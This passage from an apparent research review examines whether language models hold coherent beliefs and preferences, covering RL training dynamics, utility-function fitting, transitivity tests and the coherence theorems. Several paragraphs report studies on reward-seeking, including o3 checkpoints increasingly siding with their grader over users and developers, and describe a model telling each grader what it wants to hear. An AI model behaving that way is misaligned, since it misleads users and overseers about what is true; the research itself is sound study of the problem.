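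*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a fairly consistent character even when the reward doesn't target consistency. In a small experiment, Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and used the model's own rating of each answer as the reward. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a different persona. One claimed to be Llama 3 and another the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong found the trained models "largely self-consistent". The reward never compared one answer with another, so the consistency must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from pretraining on text in which characters tend to be consistent. Some of it may be superficial, because many of the models answered "yes" to almost any question and so would probably contradict themselves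 if asked opposite questions. Whatever made the personas consistent also did not favour any particular set of beliefs, since the personas differed across runs.

Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour may carry over to more situations than teaching the behaviour itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, a quite different task from giving advice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

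A plausible explanation is that a reason applies in many more contexts than an example does, so a model that learns the reason will act similarly in all of them. But Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour, and a model can behave well everywhere while giving conflicting answers to factual questions. The success is also not typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. When that happens, training can create a new inconsistency between the contexts where the model adopts the new behaviour and those where it keeps the old one.

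### What reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards good decisions, and good decisions don't require a model to report coherent probabilities. Suppose a key opens a box 70% of the time, a hammer works the other 30%, and the model can't tell which it needs. A model that picks the key 70% of the time and the hammer 30% succeeds 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while one that always picks the key succeeds 70%. Training therefore favours choosing the key 100% of the time, and anyone who read that 100% as the model's belief that the key will work would find the model badly overconfident.

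*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar effect in games with such a choice of tools. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged roughly as much as their training text did. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their initial reward and the best possible reward, but it moved their choice probabilities away from the ideal beliefs and toward whichever choice earned the most reward. The paper concludes that such training "does not make the model a better Bayesian". Training can also suppress a correct option that the model rarely tries. When the models almost never used the hammer, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half.

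Traits that nobody rewards can still spread if they accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict when this happens:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

In biology, $z$ measures a trait, $w$ is the number of offspring, and bars denote averages. The first term represents selection, which makes a trait more common if the individuals that have it leave more offspring. The second represents changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In reinforcement learning, the responses are the individuals, and reward determines how strongly training reinforces each one. When the researchers trained a model on school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers, internal features that initially correlated positively with reward generally became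 more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active. Most of the change came within the first five updates.

Post-training could also make models more consistent as a side effect of rewarding other traits. A contradiction between two conversations isn't a trait of either response, so it can't correlate with the reward that either one receives. But training can reinforce habits that happen to make separate answers agree, such as checking a calculation or looking up a fact.

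Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

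Training in varied environments could favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that such a trick is initially 100 times as likely as a general strategy, and that each rewarded training step multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01. If all 1,000 steps are in one environment, both grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as likely. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets only 100 steps while the general strategy gets all 1,000. The general strategy's weight then grows by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700, relative to each trick, so it ends up about 77 times as likely as any one of them.

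The evidence that reward-seeking emerges is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

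Even if varied training favours general strategies, a model could use the same strategy everywhere without having coherent beliefs about the world. A reward-seeking model, for example, would contradict itself by telling a grader who believes in the drug that it works and telling a sceptical grader that it doesn't. To do this well, it would need an accurate picture of its graders, and that picture might be coherent, just as an ideal predictor of text can have coherent beliefs about what contradictory newsletters will print. The case for coherence is stronger when the general strategy is to find the truth and the graders reliably recognise it, because true answers can't contradict each other.

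### Which objectives penalise a contradiction

| Objective | What training compares | What a contradiction does |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure training | A statement with others that it implies or contradicts | Changes which statements the model learns |
| Consistency training | Responses to a request with and without an irrelevant cue | Raises the loss |
| Self-consistency loss | Earlier and later predictions for one repeated question | Raises the loss if the predictions drift |
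| Bayesian fine-tuning | A recommendation with that of an ideal Bayesian | Nothing in itself |
| Ratings by users | A reply with what its rater likes | Nothing if no rater sees both replies |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | An answer with the correct one | Nothing in itself, though at least one of the answers is wrong and loses reward |

Only the objectives in the top three rows respond to a conflict between a model's own answers. Of these, only deductive closure training covers conflicts between different claims. It handles them when choosing the training data, then trains with the ordinary loss. Reinforcement learning often samples several responses to the same prompt (16 in Zhong's runs), but it compares only their rewards, so it reinforces two contradictory responses equally if their rewards are equally high.

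None of these methods directly penalises the fault in the share example. A loss that did so would be easy to write:

$$\big(P(A) + P(\text{not } A) - 1\big)^2$$

Developers could train a model for consistency by penalizing it when the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation don't add up to 100%. If the loss is the square of the discrepancy, answers of 60% and 50% give a loss of 0.01. A model could reduce this loss to zero by answering 50% to everything, so developers would have to combine it with a reward for accuracy. The Dutch-book reward that Andrews and Sarkar suggest would extend the consistency check to larger sets of questions.

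## Whether a model's preferences fit one utility function

A model's choices between outcomes can conflict just as its probabilities can, and none of the post-training methods described so far checks for cycles among those choices. The best-known evidence that the choices are nonetheless consistent is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which found that a single utility function describes large models' preferences well. Several tests from 2026 had more mixed results.

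### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They typically asked each question ten times, then swapped the options and asked again. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

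Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options because models often favour one letter. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. But it took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers therefore treated picking the same letter in both orders as indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts those answers as a 50% preference for each option, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new choices better.

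The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

If the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The means put all the outcomes in one order, so the fitted majority preferences cannot form a cycle. If a real model's preferences formed many cycles, the fit would be poor.

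Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately as models became more capable. The chance that three randomly sampled outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that decided every pair by a coin toss. This is a real achievement, but avoiding cycles is easier than it may seem, because three outcomes drawn from such a varied list, such as a kayak, an asteroid impact and a fall in poverty, are usually far enough apart in value to rank easily.

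GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or placed them after long software-engineering logs. The logs were unrelated to the questions, so this result doesn't contradict Geng and colleagues' finding that debates and political texts change a model's stated views.

### Lotteries, free choices and delays

A utility function over certain outcomes is not enough to make a model an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility for a lottery $L$ must also equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible results:

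$$U(L) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim L}[U(o)]$$

If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, a coin toss between them should have a utility of 0. Mazeika and colleagues included such lotteries among the options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true for "implicit" lotteries, where the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democrat winning, weighted by how likely each is to win.

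This test is stricter than expected-utility theory, which requires only that *some* scale satisfy the equation. The test uses the Thurstonian scale, which depends on how much a model's choices vary. A large gap in a small model might therefore come from using the wrong scale. However, a small gap is hard to explain unless the model's preferences over lotteries roughly follow the rule.

In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

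One result is evidence against coherence. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The fit was closer for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the models value the distant future, but hyperbolic discounters also reverse some of their choices as time passes. Suppose an agent divides each sum by $1 + 0.1t$, where $t$ is the delay in months. It prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, since these are worth $470 and $455 to it. A year later, the $1,080 is still a month away and worth $982 to the agent, so it prefers the $1,000 it can have immediately.

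### Making an option better, step by step

Philosophers often object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices proves little, because it may not extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether one does extend by varying Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each of their 100 "ladders" strengthens or weakens one property of an outcome over seven steps. In an example from the online presentation *Incoherent Values?* by MINT, the lab behind the study, the bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle step is a human who is happy for ten minutes, and the top step is a happiness more intense than any the person has ever felt.

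Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. If $p_t$ is the share of trials in which the model prefers step $t$ to a given alternative, a model passes "strict monotonicity" for that alternative when

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Each model produces 3,000 such curves. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of them without reasoning and 58.6% with it.

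| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models understood the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The errors appeared when the models compared a step with an outside option. For instance, when the alternative was saving an alligator's life, GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose the top level of happiness than the level just below it.

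Such reversals are only sometimes cycles, though Ajayi and colleagues describe them that way. If a model prefers step 6 to the alligator in 90% of trials and step 7 in 80%, the drop is a reversal, but the model still favours both steps over the alligator, so its majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it. The reversals were also mostly small, since the closest curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation on average.

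The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant trend. So at least 22% of its curves passed without clear evidence that the model responded to the steps. A flat curve can be correct, as when a model would save a life rather than accept any sum of money. But flat curves provide little evidence about whether finer preferences are coherent. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves.

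Models' preferences are more consistent when the options differ only in numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios that differed only in expected return and risk. The models almost always preferred a higher return at the same risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. Irrelevant changes, such as moving an option in the list or adding a third portfolio that was worse in every respect, still affected how strongly the models preferred one portfolio to another. When two options were nearly equal, such changes could alter which one a model chose.

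### One noisy ordering or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. A mixture of several consistent rankings could also produce them, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each time a model answers, it is equally likely to follow any of these orderings:

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
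|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | A | B | A |
| B over C over A | B | B | C |
| C over A over B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

Each ordering is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle, just as the three authors' rankings of players by height did. A single utility function can do no better than rate all three options equally and predict 50% for every pair. If the model keeps one ordering for a whole conversation, no instance has cyclic preferences. If it picks again for each question, all three answers will match the majority cycle about 30% of the time.

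The example is also the strongest cycle that a mixture can produce. Any ordering satisfies at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2, which is their total in the example. If each were 90%, no mixture of orderings could produce the cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one noisy ordering is enough. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings and both orders for each pair. They then checked a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, it must prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as often as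 the more frequent of these:

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

Choices based on a single set of utilities satisfy this condition if the noise has the same distribution for every item. In nearly every case, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than they estimated sampling error would add, even with the wording and order held fixed. In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

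With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall in $p_{ik}$ exceeded the expected amount by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B in the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The result also doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The Thurstonian formula then gives A over B 99% of the time and B over C 62% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. These rates violate the condition, although the averages form one clear ranking. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, their model cannot produce a rate for A over C that is lower than both of the other two. This rules out full cycles, as in the car example, and milder cases such as 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C.

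### Fitting a mixture

To test the alternative explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

In the mixture, a model follows ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then chooses either item with equal probability in a fraction $\alpha_k$ of comparisons, and otherwise tends to choose the item with the higher score $\theta$ in that ranking. The mixture predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases.

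The fit clearly showed more than one ranking in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, although four of those estimates were unreliable. Human answers to the car dilemmas also reflected more than one ranking. The main one, with a weight of 59%, favored protecting children and pregnant women, and a second, with a weight of 26%, favored protecting people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the main human one.

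When a model has several rankings for a factual question, they are a sign of conflicting beliefs rather than plural values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population doesn't depend on anyone's values, so the model was apparently drawing on incompatible answers, much as models did when Pham and colleagues trained them on contradictory biographies.

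In the nine remaining combinations, the fitted mixture had essentially one ranking, but the transitivity test had found violations there too. Gemma 4 31B's shortfall in the car dilemmas was 3 percentage points more than sampling error would explain, even though its mixture had only one component. Something other than a mixture must account for these violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise is hard to distinguish from multiple rankings, and unequal noise seems another good candidate.

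*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) raises further doubt. Five models without reasoning judged which of two moral violations was worse, across seven principles such as loyalty and sanctity. The researchers tested 60 sets of choices separately, one for each combination of model, severity level (six) and presentation order (two). A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 60% of the sets, but in only 13% was every choice also at least 90% certain. Only 22% were compatible with any mixture of rankings. The mixture test is strict, since even a tiny deviation counts as a failure, but the result suggests that mixtures are not a general explanation either.

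Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can create a ranking. When they averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models had transitive preferences with similar rankings. For three of those models, they report that the average ranking matched none of the separate sets.

Some of this instability may reflect indifference. In one case, reversing the presentation order nearly reversed Grok's whole ranking, as would happen if it favoured options in one position. If Grok is indifferent, Mazeika and colleagues are right to average out the effect of order. But the averaged ranking would then depend on whatever slight preferences remained, and a user who asks only once would still get an answer determined by the presentation order.

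### Two ways to ask for a price

The tests so far mostly concern which option a model prefers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the *strength* of a preference is consistent. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. For an item question, the model had to give the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. For a pair question, the model saw two priced offers and had to say how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

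If the person values items $x$ and $y$ at $U(x)$ and $U(y)$, and the listed prices are $p$ and $q$, the answer to the pair question should be

$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

Suppose the model estimates the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $360 for another, and the listed prices are $250 and $280. The second flight is a better deal by $30, so its price could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the two.

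Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and fitted item values to the average answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the domains are not directly comparable. For five of the six models, sampling error could not explain the misfit in any of the nine sets of questions. The pair answers differed significantly from the item answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons. But the two kinds of answer clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%, so most conflicts were about how much better one offer was.

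These are judgments about someone else's preferences, so a conflict may show only that the model is bad at estimating prices. The equation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy. Whatever its cause, the conflict would still be a problem for a company that lets a model shop for its customers, because how its software phrased the question could determine which offer the customer got.

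### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A utility function is most useful for predicting what an AI system will do if the system acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first fitted rankings to seven models' choices in four domains, including government policies and saving the lives of different animals. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

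They then entered the models in writing competitions. A model wrote an essay, a translation, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, and they told it in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

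| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no stated prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prizes had no detectable effect (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The effect of the plea for effort shows that the models could do better and that the judges could notice when they did. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and even the chance of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help.

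However, a plea for effort is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. They don't generally train models to work harder when they like the prize, and most users wouldn't want an assistant that did. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although the original choices were just as hypothetical. The models did poorer work for harmful prizes, which shows that a stated consequence can affect the work. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the poorer work may have been a mild form of refusal.

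The preferences a model shows when answering questions can also differ from those it shows when playing games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their final moves in games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions and the actual moves differed most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

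### How far the results conflict

A utility function can describe most of a model's choices and still leave conflicts in a large share of its longer sequences, so Mazeika and colleagues' high accuracy can be compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' low pass rate. To pass strict monotonicity, a model has to get seven comparisons in order. If a utility function predicts each choice with 94.4% accuracy, as in Zhou and Ackerman's study, and the errors are independent, it will predict all seven correctly about 67% of the time. The average pass rate in Ajayi and colleagues' study was 59.5%. The comparison is rough, because errors on neighbouring steps are probably related and a small dip can make a curve fail without changing any majority choice.

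For a similar reason, one utility function can fit well despite Chawla and colleagues' result. With enough data, a statistical test can reject a single ranking even when that ranking predicts nearly every choice. Their mixture matters most when the alternatives are close or the model is confused. Mazeika and colleagues' varied list contains relatively few such cases.

The main disagreement is about what the fitted utilities are. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models increasingly use them to guide decisions, and cite models' answers to open-ended questions as evidence. But naming a painting to save is another stated choice, similar in form to the choices used to fit the utilities. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not do better work to bring about an outcome they preferred. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities and had no reason to save effort would have written better essays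 for outcomes it ranked higher. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's ranking carries over from one stated choice to another, but not to how well it performs a task.

### Whether capability brings coherence

Mazeika and colleagues have the broadest evidence of a trend. They tested models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters, along with several proprietary models, but the strongest date from 2024. They also measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and a model that scores badly may simply misread some of the options.

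Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend in newer models. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make preferences more coherent. Their evidence against a trend is weaker than it seems, because strict monotonicity favours models with flat curves. It does show that greater capability doesn't reliably remove small reversals.

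In Chawla and colleagues' figures, newer and larger models are mostly more consistent than their predecessors. Excess violations fell in all four tasks from Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, they fell for jokes and populations but roughly doubled in the car dilemmas. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two pairs of models and the models in each pair differ in age, size and training.

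Ford and colleagues' results varied by domain. For hotels, the three proprietary models had errors of 19% to 20% of the price, and the three open-weight models had errors of 23% to 45%. For flights, the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of preferred prizes in any of the seven models they tested, but they left out the most capable models because of the cost, so they can't say whether incentives affect those models.

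Even a clear trend could have a cause other than pressure to remove conflicts between preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models also become more similar to one another, and they suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. People broadly agree that a fall in poverty is better than receiving a kayak, and that an asteroid impact is worse than either. A model that learns this shared ranking more accurately will have fewer preference cycles, even if nothing in its training compared its choices with one another.

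## What the coherence theorems prove

According to coherence arguments, a capable agent will avoid losing by its own standards, and so will end up acting like an expected-utility maximiser. This gives a reason, independent of human text, to expect consistent preferences. People who argue this way usually cite a group of mathematical results that are sound, but none of them proves that a capable agent will end up acting like an expected-utility maximiser.

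### Four axioms and a utility function

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a utility function fits an agent's preferences. Their theorem covers preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome with a known probability. It has four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Finding two careers so different that neither is better and they aren't equally good either |
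| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance of X (otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (otherwise Z) | Preferring tea to coffee, but a coin toss between coffee and water to one between tea and water |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some mix of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for any prize |

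An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ makes this true for every pair of lotteries:

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

Here $X \succsim Y$ means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and $P_X(o)$ is the probability that X gives outcome $o$. To see where the utilities come from, suppose the best outcome is a car, the worst is getting nothing, and a holiday is in between. We give the car a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that at some probability the agent is indifferent between the holiday and a gamble for the car. If that probability is 70%, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace the holiday with the gamble wherever it appears, so every lottery reduces to some chance of a car, and the agent prefers the higher chance.

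The theorem shows that a short list of numbers can describe preferences with a certain structure. It does not concern trades, losses or exploitation. To predict that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, we still need a reason to think that the agents' preferences will have that structure. Dutch books and money pumps are supposed to provide that reason.

### The Dutch-book theorem and its converse

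By the Dutch-book theorem, any agent that bets at incoherent probabilities can be offered a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. The guaranteed loss from answering 60% and 50% to opposite questions is one example.

The theorem also covers conditional probabilities, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) shows in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. With his numbers, suppose that an agent prices three tickets on tomorrow's weather and a football match:

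| Ticket | Agent's price | The trader |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if it rains | 0.60 | Sells it to the agent |
| Pays 1 if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry | 0.70 | Sells it to the agent |
| Pays 1 if it rains and the match is cancelled | 0.20 | Buys it from the agent |

The last price is too low. It should be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The trader therefore makes 0.40 if the day is dry and 0.10 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

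The converse is that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet at its stated price has an expected gain of zero, so any collection of these bets does too. But a collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to be coherent, since coherent agents might face sure losses too.

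Both results assume that the agent will buy and sell at the same price. An agent could instead pay at most 0.40 for a bet on rain and charge at least 0.60 for one, and do the same for a bet on a dry day. A trader would pay at least 1.20 to buy both bets from this agent and receive at most 0.80 for selling both to it, so there is no Dutch book. Yet no single probability of rain explains why the agent refuses to trade at any price between 0.40 and 0.60. Yudkowsky agrees that quoting one price is a bad idea in real life, because the other party may know more, and treats the assumption as shorthand for a longer argument.

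The theorem also doesn't constrain preferences. An agent with coherent probabilities can still prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

### Money pumps

Cyclic preferences like these expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent starts with a mushroom pizza and 10 coins, and will pay 1 coin to swap any pizza for one it prefers.

| Swap | Pizza afterwards | Coins afterwards |
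|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 10 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 9 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 8 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 7 |

The agent has its first pizza back and is 3 coins poorer. An agent that accepts only swaps that raise its utility can't end up this way, because it would have to finish with more utility than it started with.

This pump works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. If it knew that these offers were coming, and that refusing one would end them, it could reason backwards and see that accepting onion would lead it to accept mushroom, which it likes less than pineapple. It would therefore buy the pineapple pizza for 1 coin and stop there, with something it prefers to what it had. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight, and they usually define a money pump as a sure loss that the agent suffers even though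 it knows every offer in advance.

Yudkowsky's pump against violations of Independence uses the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the preference for the certain million requires

$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

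and the preference for the 45% chance requires

$$0.45\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.5\,u(\$1\text{m})$$

Doubling both sides of the last line gives the reverse of the one above it, so no utility function fits both preferences.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining that a coin toss decides whether someone gets to play at all. A switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, determines whether they would play for that or for a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, their options are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If they win the toss, their options become a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back.

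Again, someone who foresaw this would keep the first penny. But if moving the switch were free, they would lose money another way. They would pay to have it locked at $5 million before the toss, although they could get the same gamble for nothing by leaving the switch alone afterwards. To avoid this loss too, they would have to stick to their original plan when they no longer liked it. So whether violating Independence loses an agent money depends on how the agent treats its earlier plans.

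### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky's essay argues that agents who avoid dominated strategies must look like expected-utility maximisers, and builds up the parts of expected utility one at a time.

An example with fruit illustrates the argument for consistent trade-offs. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. Yudkowsky argues that if no fixed exchange rate could explain someone's trades, other trades would have left them with more fruit. Similarly, if a hospital administrator aims only to save lives but their spending doesn't fit any fixed price per life, the same budget could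 have saved more people.

Yudkowsky assumes that the agent weights each uncertain outcome by some number, and asks what conditions these weights must meet. Suppose it gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7. If someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, it values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It would therefore give up a whole apple for an offer that pays 0.8 apples either way, so the weights can't add up to more than 1. A similar example shows that they can't add up to less. Weights that meet these conditions behave like probabilities.

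In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than a proof, and he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the full case. He concludes that if humans can't see an advanced AI defeating its own purposes, they should by default expect it to look roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, though he allows that it might still go in circles in ways too complicated for humans to notice.

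### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the usual argument in three steps:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

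His objection is to the opening step. He goes through the theorems that people cite and finds that none of them has this content.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that meet four axioms fit a utility function | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | The same for another set of axioms, with probabilities derived from preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
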